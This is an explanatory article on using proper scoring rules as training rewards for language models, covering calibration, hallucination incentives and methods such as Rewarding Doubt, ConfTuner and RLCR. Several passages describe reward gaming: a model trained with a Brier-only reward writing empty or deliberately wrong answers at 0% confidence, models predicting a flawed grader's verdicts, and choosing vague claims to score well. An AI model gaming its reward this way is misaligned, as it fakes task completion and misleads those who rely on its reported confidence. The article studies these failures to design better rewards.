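# Proper scoring rules as rewards for language models: calibrated probabilities and vague claims

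## Scoring rules and why they are tried as rewards

A scoring rule is a function that turns a probability forecast and the eventual outcome into a number. For example, if a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance, the rule scores that forecast once the day has turned out wet or dry. Glenn Brier proposed the best-known rule in 1950. Statisticians use scoring rules to compare forecasters and to fit statistical models. More recently, machine-learning researchers have tried them as rewards for language models, the programs behind chatbots. The model writes an answer with a probability attached, a person or program checks the answer, and training makes outputs that scored well more likely.

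Strictly proper scoring rules are appealing as rewards because a forecaster gets the best score on average only by reporting the probability it actually holds. If this carries over to language models, a developer could get a model to report its uncertainty honestly without having to read its beliefs from its internals. But the guarantee applies to claims that turn out true or false, such as "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932." Ordinary writing is full of sentences like "Sydney is expensive," which aren't obviously claims of that kind.

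### Why the honest report wins

An event either happens (Y = 1) or doesn't (Y = 0). A forecaster believes it will happen with probability p and reports the probability q. The score here is a loss, so lower is better, and its negative can serve as a reward. A scoring rule is proper if, for every p, reporting q = p minimizes the forecaster's expected loss. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected loss. A rule that gives every report a score of zero is proper but not strictly proper.

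The Brier score is the squared difference (Y − q)². With probability p the event happens and the loss is (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it doesn't, and the loss is q². The expected loss is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on q. The other term is zero at q = p and positive everywhere else, so the expected score is best only when q = p.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. As a loss, it is −log q if the event happens and −log(1 − q) if it doesn't, so the expected loss is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q). Its slope in q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), which is negative below p and positive above it, so the only minimum is again at q = p.

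The absolute error |Y − q| looks like an equally sensible way to measure a miss, and it fails. Here are the expected losses of a forecaster who believes 60%:

| Report | Absolute error | Brier | Log (natural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 | infinite |

Under absolute error, this forecaster does best by claiming certainty. The expected loss, p + q(1 − 2p), is linear in the report q, so the best report is 100% for any belief p above a half and 0% for any belief below it. At exactly a half, every report has the same expected loss. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, includes the three losses and this failure as exercises.

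Expected Brier and log losses are both lowest when forecasters report their true beliefs, but the two scores penalize exaggeration very differently. If a forecaster believes 90% and says 100%, this adds only (1.0 − 0.9)² = 0.01 to the expected Brier loss but makes the expected log loss infinite. Because the log score is unbounded, one confident miss can outweigh a whole batch of good forecasts, whereas the Brier score limits the loss from any single forecast. *Proper Scoring Rules* lists as an open question why anyone would choose a proper rule other than the log score. Boundedness seems like a decent reason when the score is a training reward.

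### Calibration, accuracy and informativeness

A forecaster is calibrated when the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, restate the strict definition that the statistician Philip Dawid gave in 1982: for every value t, it rains on about a fraction t of the days when the forecast probability of rain is t.

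Calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in some town. Ana says 30% every morning, so she is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help people decide which days to take an umbrella. Ben says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and it rains at those rates. He is also calibrated, and his forecasts do help people decide. Cora has Ben's information but rounds his forecasts to 100% and 0%, so she is not calibrated. If accuracy means landing on the right side of 50%, she and Ben are both right on 90% of days.

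Ana's average Brier score is 0.21, Ben's 0.09 and Cora's 0.10. The score combines a penalty for miscalibration with a reduction for telling wet days from dry ones, and Ana gets no reduction. Cora's overconfidence raises her score surprisingly little, for the reason given above.

The usual summary of calibration for language models is expected calibration error, or ECE. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, define it by sorting n answers into groups B₁, B₂, … of similar confidence and computing

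ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) × |accuracy in Bₘ − average confidence in Bₘ|.

If a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and 70% of them are right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence and 55% of them are right, its ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14. Ana's ECE is zero. ECE alone is a poor training target because a model could reach a perfect value by giving its overall success rate as its confidence in every answer. Yaldiz and colleagues recommend reading ECE alongside the spread of confidence values, because values that all cluster in one place carry little information, whatever the ECE.

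### Two kinds of confidence, and what a reward changes

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" can serve as the model's confidence in answer B. The model can also write out a probability as part of its text, such as "Confidence: 80%", which is called verbalized confidence.

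When an answer is longer than a single letter, the probability a model gives to its wording is no longer the same as the probability it gives to the claim. "It will rain next week" and "Expect rain next week" make the same claim, but each string has its own probability, which depends on phrasing as well as on the weather. Reasoning before the answer causes a separate problem. Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 outputs per question from three Qwen3 models, with some reasoning before each final answer. Depending on the model and dataset, the final answer token had a probability above 0.99 in 94.6% to 99.9% of outputs, whether or not the answer was right. Their explanation is that the reasoning has already settled the answer and the last token only copies it. If so, that token's probability measures how clearly the reasoning settled on an answer, not how likely that answer is to be correct.

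Written confidence is also easy to reward. In reinforcement learning, the model samples several outputs for a prompt, and a reward function gives each one a number. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to maximize the expected reward over the model's own outputs, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The reward function can be any computation on the finished text, so it can extract the written "80%", check whether the answer was right, and return a Brier or log score. However, the algorithm can only strengthen what the model sometimes writes. Yaldiz and colleagues argue that this is why ordinary reinforcement learning failed to improve token-level calibration, since nearly every sample was already close to certainty and the algorithm had nothing better to strengthen.

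### Why a correctness-only reward makes guessing pay

The common reward for questions with known answers is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a 10% chance of guessing somebody's birthday, a guess gets 0.1 on average and "I don't know" gets 0. Kalai and colleagues state the general result that, under any grader that gives only 0 or 1 and gives 0 for abstaining, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes. The reward also doesn't depend on stated confidence, so the same answer gets the same score whether the model calls it "certain" or "a wild guess".

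This is half of their account of hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models produce. (They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew the date, and got three different wrong dates.) The other half concerns pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to match a large body of text. Its loss is −log of the probability that the model gives to the training text, so pretraining already uses the log score, with strings as the events.

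Pretraining makes models fairly well calibrated about strings, and Kalai and colleagues give a short argument why. Their argument considers all the strings to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. The gap between those strings' total probability under the model and their share of the real text is δ. If we multiply the model's probabilities for those strings by a factor s and renormalize, the slope of the loss at s = 1 has size δ. When δ isn't zero, some small rescaling lowers the loss, so a model flexible enough to learn that rescaling should finish training with a small δ.

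And a calibrated model of this kind has to make mistakes. The authors compare generating text with the easier task of sorting strings into valid ones and errors, and they prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| and |E| count the valid and erroneous strings. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot classify claims about birthdays that it has not seen, and each person has 364 wrong dates against one right one. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, the authors expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of them wrong.

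A finished product can still avoid hallucinating. A program that answers a fixed list of questions and says "I don't know" to the rest never hallucinates, though it isn't a calibrated model of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper for general readers, adds that higher accuracy alone cannot eliminate hallucination, since some questions have no answer that a model of any size could find. Models also need to abstain when they don't know, which later training could teach them if the tests didn't penalize it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know".

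Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the test instructions. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t). This simplifies to (p − t)/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is above t. The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5 and 9 for t = 0.9. (For t = 0.75 the paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) Some school exams have long penalized wrong answers in a similar way. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated openly because no single model can be best for every tester if the threshold is hidden. They also want it added to the mainstream benchmarks, because another specialist hallucination test would leave the main leaderboards unchanged.

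A single threshold t shows only whether the model's confidence is above or below t, so the scheme is proper but not strictly proper. Averaging over thresholds fixes this. Multiplying the scores at each t by 1 − t means that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, without changing when answering beats abstaining. A forecaster with stated confidence q answers at every threshold below q. Averaged over all t from 0 to 1, the score is q − q²/2 for a right answer and −q²/2 for a wrong one. This is half of Y − (Y − q)², where Y is now 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term is credit for correctness, and the second is a Brier penalty.

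Kalai and colleagues' framework classifies every plausible response as either valid or an error, and they acknowledge its limits. For an open-ended request such as a biography, they count a response with one or more falsehoods as an error, though they grant that degrees of error would be more natural. They also describe a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about cellphones. The prompt and the response don't determine whether that answer is an error, so the case doesn't fit their definition, and they leave extending the definition to later work.

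The phone question is ambiguous because it has two distinct readings, and someone could ask which one the user meant. "Sydney is expensive" is vague. It has one meaning but no sharp boundary, and asking the speaker may well not produce one. The paper's framework has no separate category for vague sentences, so a grader would have to classify this one as a valid response or an error before doing any of the arithmetic above.

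### Overconfidence after standard training

There is fair evidence that the usual training methods leave models overconfident, though studies measure overconfidence in different ways. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's histograms for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model's token probabilities match its accuracy well, but they match it less closely after reinforcement learning.

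The best evidence here on written confidence comes from *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The paper studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which one they prefer, and its ratings serve as the reward. On a set of commonsense questions, stated confidence varied over a range of values in models from before this training, but was nearly always near the top of the scale in their counterparts from after it.

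Leng and colleagues then looked for the cause in the reward models. They made two copies of each response and attached a random high confidence score to one and a random low score to the other. For responses that people had preferred in the original data, one widely available reward model rated the high-confidence copy higher in 2,884 cases and the low-confidence copy higher in 89. It also favored high confidence by 2,598 to 374 for responses that people had rejected, where high confidence is harder to justify. A second model had a much weaker bias in the same direction, at roughly 59% to 41% for the rejected responses. Training on such ratings rewards a language model for expressing high confidence.

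In one of their fixes, Leng and colleagues rate the response with the confidence score removed, then add a bonus proportional to (rating − recent average rating) × (stated confidence − 0.5). Like absolute error, this bonus is linear in the stated confidence, so a model that expects to beat the average even slightly does best by claiming full confidence instead of its honest probability. The method still lowered ECE compared with standard training in their experiments, so an improper reward can still improve on a biased one.

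The evidence on correctness-only rewards is narrower. Yaldiz and colleagues trained the three Qwen3 models on 500 commonsense questions with a reward of 1 or 0. For the smallest model, accuracy rose from 67.5% to 73.7% and ECE fell from 29.9 to 24.4 percentage points. Supervised training on the correct answers cut ECE to 7.4 points, but accuracy reached only 68.6%. The models were already overconfident before training, so reinforcement learning did not create the overconfidence in this experiment. Yaldiz and colleagues attribute most of the small drop in ECE to better accuracy, since the confidence values hardly changed. They measured confidence as token probability, so the result doesn't directly show what happens to written confidence. The models in both papers' main experiments have eight billion parameters or fewer, so the findings may not hold for the largest systems.

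### Where the training idea came from

Interest in calibrated claims goes back to a discussion about lying in *Truthful AI*, where Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) distinguished an honest system, which asserts only what it believes, from a truthful one, which avoids stating falsehoods. They preferred truthfulness as a standard, partly because it doesn't depend on what it means for a program to believe something. Perfect truthfulness is unattainable, so they proposed that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that the system could feasibly have recognized as such. Any such standard requires an estimate of how likely a statement is to be false.

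In *Truthful and honest AI*, a call for research from about the same time, Evans observed that a language model was usually called calibrated when its probabilities for different completions matched how often they were correct. He thought the calibration of claims or beliefs might matter more. For example, the useful quantity is the probability the model assigns to rain next week, and the probability it assigns to the string "Next week it will rain" is at best a proxy for that. He suggested that models should put their confidence into words, as people do. He asked for work on fine-tuning them to write things like "I am not sure, but I think" followed by a claim and "40% confidence", with the number reflecting the model's own knowledge, and described this as relatively unexplored. He also wanted definitions of truthfulness to deal with ambiguity and figurative language, which is harder than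 it may seem.

In *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, Jacob Hilton of OpenAI approached the programme from the engineering side. He wanted a text assistant that expresses uncertainty where its claims might be false, but doesn't hedge claims that most people would find silly to hedge. He suggested as a target that 99.9% of its unhedged claims in ordinary use should not be negligent falsehoods. But he noted that the criteria for judging a model's statements were unclear, for instance on controversial questions, and that the suggestions in *Truthful AI* were "not yet precise enough to be turned into training objectives".

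A scoring rule addresses part of that complaint. It computes an exact number from a probability and an outcome, so nobody has to decide how much hedging is too much. But somebody still has to supply the outcome, and Hilton's worry about imprecise criteria applies to deciding what it takes for a claim to count as true.

### What the proof assumes

The derivations above took four things for granted.

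1. The claim is fixed before the forecaster reports. An honest forecaster's expected Brier loss is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a coin flip and about 0.01 for a claim held at 99%. The rule makes honesty the best policy for a given claim, and it makes easy claims cheaper than hard ones, so a model that writes its own claims has a reason to pick them for their score.

2. The claim has a definite outcome. Y is 1 or 0. If nothing settles whether "Sydney is expensive" is true, (Y − q)² has no value until somebody chooses one, and p is no longer clearly the probability of anything.

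3. The resolver reports that outcome. The resolver is the person, program or rule that decides whether a claim counts as true when the score is computed. A forecaster minimizes its loss by predicting the resolver's verdict. Suppose an automatic grader passes every right answer and also a tenth of the wrong ones. A model with a 60% chance of being right then does best by saying 64%, and training will teach it to.

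4. The forecast doesn't change the outcome. A published prediction that a bank will fail can help to bring the failure about. Then p depends on q, and the term p(1 − p), which dropped out of the derivation because no report could affect it, is back in play: a forecaster can lower its expected loss by choosing the report that makes the event more nearly certain.

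## Rewarding Doubt: a log score for confidence in factual answers

Evans had asked for models that follow a claim with words like "40% confidence". Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained one in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. They gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, arithmetic problems sorted by type and difficulty, and measured how often it solved each type. If it solved 19% of the problems of one type, they labeled its answers to that type "Confidence: 19%" in the training data, whether the answers were right or wrong. After training on about 10,000 such examples of addition and subtraction, the model could write a confidence level after its answers to new problems.

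The skill carried over to other arithmetic, but unevenly. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming any prime below 208, the stated confidences had a Brier score of 0.22, compared with 0.34 for a single fixed probability chosen to fit the training problems. On multiplication and division, both scored about 0.15, and the probability that GPT-3 gave to its answer tokens did better, at 0.10.

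The labels were also crude, because they were averages over groups of questions. "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low label because GPT-3 fails most two-digit multiplications. Lin and colleagues called their supervised method "less principled and flexible" than reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule, and chose it partly because OpenAI's interface made it easier. Later work trained on whether each individual answer was right.

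### Training the confidence and leaving the answer alone

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues tried the reinforcement-learning version on trivia questions in *Rewarding Doubt* (2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Their prompt asks for an answer and a whole number from 0 to 10, where 0 means the model is certain its answer is wrong and 10 means it is certain the answer is right. Dividing this number by ten gives the reported probability q. The prompt doesn't give the model a role such as "expert", because they noticed that such roles changed the stated confidence.

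During training, the model first writes an answer, and a program checks it. The model then takes the question and answer as fixed input and writes its confidence, and the reward trains only this second step. This satisfies the proof's first assumption, that the claim is fixed before the forecaster reports. If the reward also trained the answer, the model could earn the maximum by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. Methods that train both, such as the one in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore also reward correctness.

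The resolver here is a rough checking program. It compares the words of the model's answer with those of each accepted answer and computes an F1 score, which combines the share of the model's words that appear in the accepted answer with the share of the accepted answer's words that appear in the model's. Any score above 0.5 counts as correct. If the accepted answer is "John Quincy Adams", the answer "John Adams" scores 0.8, so the program would mark it correct even though it names a different president. The model learns to predict how this program will grade its answers, including when the grade is wrong.

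### What a confident error costs

The reward is log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with confidence 10 would get log 0, which is minus infinity, so Bani-Harouni and colleagues limit q to between 0.001 and 0.999. (The formula in their appendix misplaces this limit for wrong answers and leaves that penalty infinite, but the text makes the intention clear.) They then rescale the reward to run from −1 to 1 and give −3 for output in the wrong format.

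The table shows the reward before and after rescaling, assuming the rescaling is linear. The scale from 0 to 10 cannot express 99%, so the 99% row only shows the shape of the rule. The last row shows the reward for a confidence of 10.

| Stated confidence | Right | Wrong | Right, rescaled | Wrong, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.51 | −0.92 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| 90% | −0.11 | −2.30 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
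| 99% | −0.01 | −4.61 | 1.00 | −0.33 |
| 99.9% | −0.001 | −6.91 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

Under the log score, raising the reported confidence from 90% to 99% adds about 0.10 to the score if the answer is right and subtracts 2.30 if it is wrong, so it raises the expected score only if the answer has more than a 96% chance of being right. The same change doubles the log-score loss on a wrong answer but raises the Brier loss only from 0.81 to 0.98. A wrong answer at 90% still earns a positive rescaled reward. This does no harm, because adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change which report is best.

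*Rewarding Doubt* includes no run with a Brier reward in the same set-up, so its results don't show whether the log score's steeper penalty helps. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) study the choice of reward function itself in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*.

### What the proof covers

The paper uses the standard proof for the log score, which shows that if an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the reported confidence q equals p. A policy that reports each answer's p is calibrated, since 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence will be right.

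This holds slightly less exactly on the eleven-point scale. A 10 earns more than a 9 on average only when the chance of being right is above about 98%, so a model that is 95% sure does best to say 9. Bani-Harouni and colleagues reasonably call the effect of the clipping minor, but the coarse scale has a larger effect.

The meaning of p is less obvious, because a particular answer to a trivia question is simply right or wrong. Rewarding Doubt defines p as the likelihood that the answer is correct given the model's internal knowledge, and acknowledges that nobody can observe it. We can read p as the best prediction of the checker's verdict that the network could make from what it computes about the question and answer. The theorem doesn't establish how good that prediction is. A model that couldn't tell which of its answers were right would get the most reward by reporting its overall accuracy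 every time. Its reports would be calibrated but unhelpful, like Ana's 30% chance of rain.

### Results on trivia, and on other questions

So the experiments need a second measure besides ECE, and "Rewarding Doubt" uses AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. It is 0.5 when confidence carries no information about correctness and 1 when every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

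The main experiment trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, on the TriviaQA dataset. It took seven days on one graphics processor. These are the results on TriviaQA for the trained model and some of the alternatives:

| Source of the confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, before training | 0.346 | 0.586 |
| Five guesses, each with a probability | 0.161 | 0.667 |
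| Average token probability of the answer | 0.316 | 0.780 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.113 | 0.821 |
| Trained probe | 0.019 | 0.817 |
| *Rewarding Doubt* | 0.023 | 0.859 |

Before training, the model gave most answers a confidence of 8 or more, although only 63% of them were right. After training, it used much more of the scale, and accuracy stayed at 63%. Two versions of Leng and colleagues' preference-based training left ECE at 0.33 and 0.36 in the same comparison.

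The strongest competing method is a trained probe, a small separate network that reads the language model's internal activations and learns from labelled examples whether an answer is right. Its ECE on TriviaQA is indistinguishable from that of *Rewarding Doubt*, and it had the lower ECE on all four of the other models tested, which had between three and nine billion parameters. On the two Qwen models, *Rewarding Doubt* still had an ECE of 0.15 and 0.13 after reinforcement learning. *Rewarding Doubt* had the better AUROC on three of the four models and about the same on the last. The comparison is imperfect because the probe's prompt didn't ask for a confidence and the answers differed. On the smallest Qwen model, 25% of the answers were right with the probe's prompt, against 42% with *Rewarding Doubt*.

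Reinforcement learning looks better on questions from other datasets. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the model trained on TriviaQA had an ECE of 0.11, down from 0.45 before training, and an AUROC of 0.66, up from 0.51. The probe's ECE there was 0.21. On CommonsenseQA, AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64, but ECE didn't improve (0.28 before, 0.29 after). Bani-Harouni and colleagues reasonably take this as an example of ECE missing something useful, but a user who trusted the stated probabilities would be misled as much as before.

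Rewarding Doubt also trained a model on QAMPARI, whose questions have several correct answers, with a confidence for each answer. About a quarter of the answers were right, and the untrained model's ECE was 0.53. Training lowered it to 0.08 in one of the paper's tables and 0.11 in another, though both appear to report the same experiment. A model trained only on single-answer trivia got 0.18 on these questions, so much of the improvement seems to transfer to a different format.

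### Training on the loss directly

Supervised learning doesn't need to observe p, because a strictly proper loss needs only the outcome, and its expected value is lowest when the predicted probability equals p. Bani-Harouni and colleagues argue instead that because p is unobservable, supervised learning would need an artificial target for it, like the group averages used in 2022. Lin and colleagues had already used a strictly proper loss in one of their comparisons, where GPT-3 learned to predict the word "True" or "False" after its own answer, and its probability for "True" served as the confidence.

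But written confidence poses a technical problem. An ordinary classifier outputs a number that varies smoothly with its parameters, so a training program can compute how the loss changes when the parameters change. A language model outputs a token such as "80", which can't change gradually into "81", so the program can't do the same calculation on the written number. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) solves this problem by using the probabilities of all the confidence tokens the model could have written.

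Suppose the allowed tokens are 0, 1, …, N, where token i stands for the probability i/N. Let wᵢ be the model's probability of writing token i, rescaled so that these probabilities sum to 1. With Y = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the tokenized Brier score is

loss = Σ wᵢ (Y − i/N)².

This is the Brier loss averaged over every confidence the model might have written. The weights wᵢ vary smoothly with the parameters, so the program can compute the gradient of this loss exactly, without sampling a confidence.

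The theorem in *ConfTuner* says that the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the token nearest to p. For each token, the expected Brier loss is (i/N − p)² + p(1 − p), by the same algebra as before. The expected tokenized score is a weighted average of these fixed costs, and a weighted average is lowest when all the weight is on the cheapest item. (If p lies exactly halfway between two tokens, any mixture of the two does equally well.)

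This rules out one kind of false calibration. If p = 0.7, a model that writes "100" 70% of the time and "0" otherwise has an average report of 70, but its expected loss is 0.42, compared with 0.21 for writing "70" every time. The theorem does not guarantee that training reaches the minimum, or that the result holds on new questions. Li and colleagues say that calibration in practice also depends on the data, the model and the optimization.

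Their results bear this out. They trained three models of seven or eight billion parameters on HotpotQA, whose questions usually take several steps of reasoning, and tested them there and on four other datasets. The average ECE fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for a Llama model and from 0.44 to 0.19 for a Ministral model. For a Qwen model it fell only from 0.38 to 0.29, and on HotpotQA itself Qwen's ECE was still 0.42. Yet Qwen and Ministral trained on the same loss, the tokenized Brier score with a scale from 0 to 9, and the theorem applies equally to both. (For Llama the authors used a scale from 0 to 100 and added a term to the loss that was meant to keep the model close to its original version.)

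When the Llama model had to state its confidence before its answer, average ECE rose from 0.11 to 0.18, which suggests that it uses the answer it has just written to judge its confidence. In another experiment, the trained model expressed its uncertainty in ordinary language, and OpenAI's GPT-4o estimated the probability that each phrase implied. ECE was then 0.15, compared with 0.19 for the untrained model. Training slightly lowered Llama's accuracy, for example from 36% to 33% on HotpotQA, despite the extra term in its loss.

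Li and colleagues needed 2,000 examples and four minutes on four graphics processors, so their method is far cheaper than seven days of reinforcement learning. Whether it is as good is hard to say, because neither paper tests the other's method. Both report TriviaQA figures for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | Trained on | ECE on TriviaQA | AUROC on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ConfTuner* | HotpotQA | 0.039 | 0.68 |
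| *Rewarding Doubt* | TriviaQA | 0.026 | 0.88 |

The gap in AUROC is large, but one model had trained on TriviaQA and the other hadn't, and the two teams checked answers differently.

In principle, the two approaches are closely related. If a reinforcement-learning program sampled a confidence token and used the negative Brier loss as the reward, the average reward would be exactly the negative of the tokenized Brier score. Sampling gives a noisy estimate of a sum that ConfTuner computes in full. The log reward could also be averaged without sampling. *Rewarding Doubt* allows only eleven reports, so a program could compute the reward for each one, weight it by the model's probability of writing that report, and add the results.

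### When sampling is necessary

In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) describe another link between rewards and losses. They design small models that choose among fixed options, for example to decide which office should handle a letter from a court. Such a model outputs a probability pₐ for each option a, rather than writing a confidence.

Suppose the program picks option a with probability pₐ and learns whether it was right (cₐ = 1) or wrong (cₐ = 0). It pays the model cₐ − pₐ. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, multiplies this payment by the slope of log pₐ with respect to the model's parameters, written ∇ log pₐ. The average update is

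Σ pₐ (cₐ − pₐ) ∇ log pₐ

= Σ (cₐ − pₐ) ∇pₐ

= −½ ∇ Σ (pₐ − cₐ)².

The second line follows because p times the slope of log p is the slope of p, and the third uses the chain rule. The final sum is the Brier loss over all the options, so on average the model moves down the slope of that loss, with a step half the size of the slope. Antunes and colleagues credit the observation to the developer of eve-rlcd, an open-source decision model.

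Subtracting pₐ makes the reward depend on how sure the model already was. If the model gives an office 80% and picks it, the reward is 0.2 if the choice is right and −0.8 if it is wrong. Under a correctness-only reward, a right choice would always earn 1, and training would keep pushing the most likely option towards certainty.

The payment, however, is not itself a proper score. With two options, a forecaster who believed 90% and wanted the highest average payment would report 70%, because a lower pₐ makes each payment larger. The identity holds because REINFORCE treats each payment as a constant and ignores its dependence on pₐ. *Rewarding Doubt* avoids this problem because the written number is the action, and the reward depends only on that number and the outcome.

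According to Antunes and colleagues, reinforcement learning is the right tool when the only feedback is the outcome of the chosen option. For example, an office that receives a misdirected letter may reply that it belongs elsewhere without saying where. When the correct option is known, the program can compute the loss over all the options, which has the same optimum and no sampling noise. Antunes and colleagues had labels giving the correct option and trained directly on a sum of log and quadratic losses.

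Sampling is also hard to avoid when the model writes out its reasoning before its confidence and the reward is meant to improve that reasoning, because there are too many possible passages of reasoning to sum over. Neither condition applies to *Rewarding Doubt*. Once the program has checked an answer, it can calculate the reward for each of the eleven possible confidences.

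## A Brier penalty added to a correctness reward

*Rewarding Doubt* could use a scoring rule as its whole reward because it trained only the model's confidence in its answers. Developers usually want to improve the answers too. If one reward trains both, the model can choose its answer to raise its score, and a proper scoring rule alone then gives it an incentive to answer incorrectly.

Suppose the model's best answer to a question about a capital city has probability p = 0.6 of being right. If the reward is the negative of the Brier loss, giving that answer with an honest 60% confidence earns −p(1 − p) = −0.24 on average. But the model could instead answer "a teapot" with 0% confidence. That answer is certain to be wrong, so the stated confidence is exactly right and the reward is 0, the highest the Brier score allows. Only an answer that is certain to be right can match that. The log score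 has the same flaw, with an average reward of −0.67 for the honest attempt and 0 for "a teapot".

Answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence earns the same reward as a silly answer with 0% confidence, if the checking program counts "Unknown" as wrong. ECE doesn't reveal this problem either, since a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has an ECE of zero.

Researchers at MIT produced this failure in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (ICLR 2026). They took a model already trained to answer questions and trained it further with the Brier score as the only reward for the whole output. The model soon wrote empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, and its accuracy and ECE were both zero. When they applied the same reward only to the text after the answer, accuracy was 62%, down from 63% at the start, and ECE was 0.08.

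### Paying for a right answer

The method that the paper proposes, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), trains the answer and the confidence together. It adds the Brier score to the ordinary correctness reward:

reward = Y − (Y − q)².

A right answer (Y = 1) gets a reward of 1 at full confidence, 0.75 at 50% and 0 at 0%. A wrong answer (Y = 0) gets −1, −0.25 and 0 at those same confidence levels.

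The expected correctness reward is p, and the expected Brier loss is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The expected total is therefore

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

For any given answer, the best report is q = p, which earns p² on average. This reward rises with p. The answer with a 60% chance of being correct now earns 0.36 on average and the teapot still earns 0, so the model does better by trying to answer correctly.

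The theorem in *Beyond Binary Rewards* assumes that each possible answer has some probability p of being right, and it identifies two incentives. For any answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals p. Among answers whose confidence equals p, the expected reward is highest for the answer most likely to be right. As in *Rewarding Doubt*, p describes a predictor's uncertainty, since the answer itself is either right or wrong. The theorem also assumes that the question is given, but a model that chose its own claims could raise p by keeping them vague.

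### How heavy the penalty can be

The Brier penalty must not be too large compared with the payment for a right answer. Write the reward as λY − S(q, Y), where λ is that payment and S is a strictly proper loss. On average, an honest report earns

W(p) = λp − pS(p, 1) − (1 − p)S(p, 0),

and we want W to rise with p. A small increase in p also moves the honest report, but that report is already at its best value, where a small change makes no difference to first order. What remains is

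W′(p) = λ − S(p, 1) + S(p, 0).

The condition is therefore S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p, which means that a right answer must never get a lower reward than a wrong answer with the same stated confidence. The printed proof has some sign errors, but its condition is correct.

RLCR only just meets this condition. It gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, and for the Brier loss the difference is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which approaches 1 as p approaches 0. If we multiply the Brier loss by k, the condition becomes k(1 − 2p) ≤ 1. For any k above 1, this fails when p is below (k − 1)/(2k), which is 25% for k = 2.

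A log-loss penalty at equal weight is worse, because a wrong answer can score much higher than a right one. At 10% confidence, a right answer scores 1 + ln 0.1 = −1.30 and a wrong one scores ln 0.9 = −0.11. The difference in loss, ln((1 − p)/p), grows without limit as the confidence p approaches 0, so no finite reward for correctness is large enough to make right answers score higher at every p.

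The table shows the average reward for an honest report under each rule.

| Chance of being right | Brier score only | Correctness − Brier loss | Correctness − 2 × Brier loss | Correctness − log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

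With the doubled Brier loss, the average reward falls until p reaches 25% and returns to zero at 50%. With log loss, it falls until about 27% and returns to zero at about 65%, so a model with a 60% chance of being right does slightly better by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong.

The abstract of *Beyond Binary Rewards* extends the result to any bounded proper scoring rule, but the appendix explains that boundedness guarantees only that some λ is large enough. The doubled Brier loss, for example, is bounded and still fails at λ = 1. Log loss also becomes safe if the reported probabilities are limited. With *Rewarding Doubt*'s limits of 0.1% and 99.9%, the losses for a right and a wrong answer never differ by more than ln 999, so a reward of about 6.9 for each right answer would be enough.

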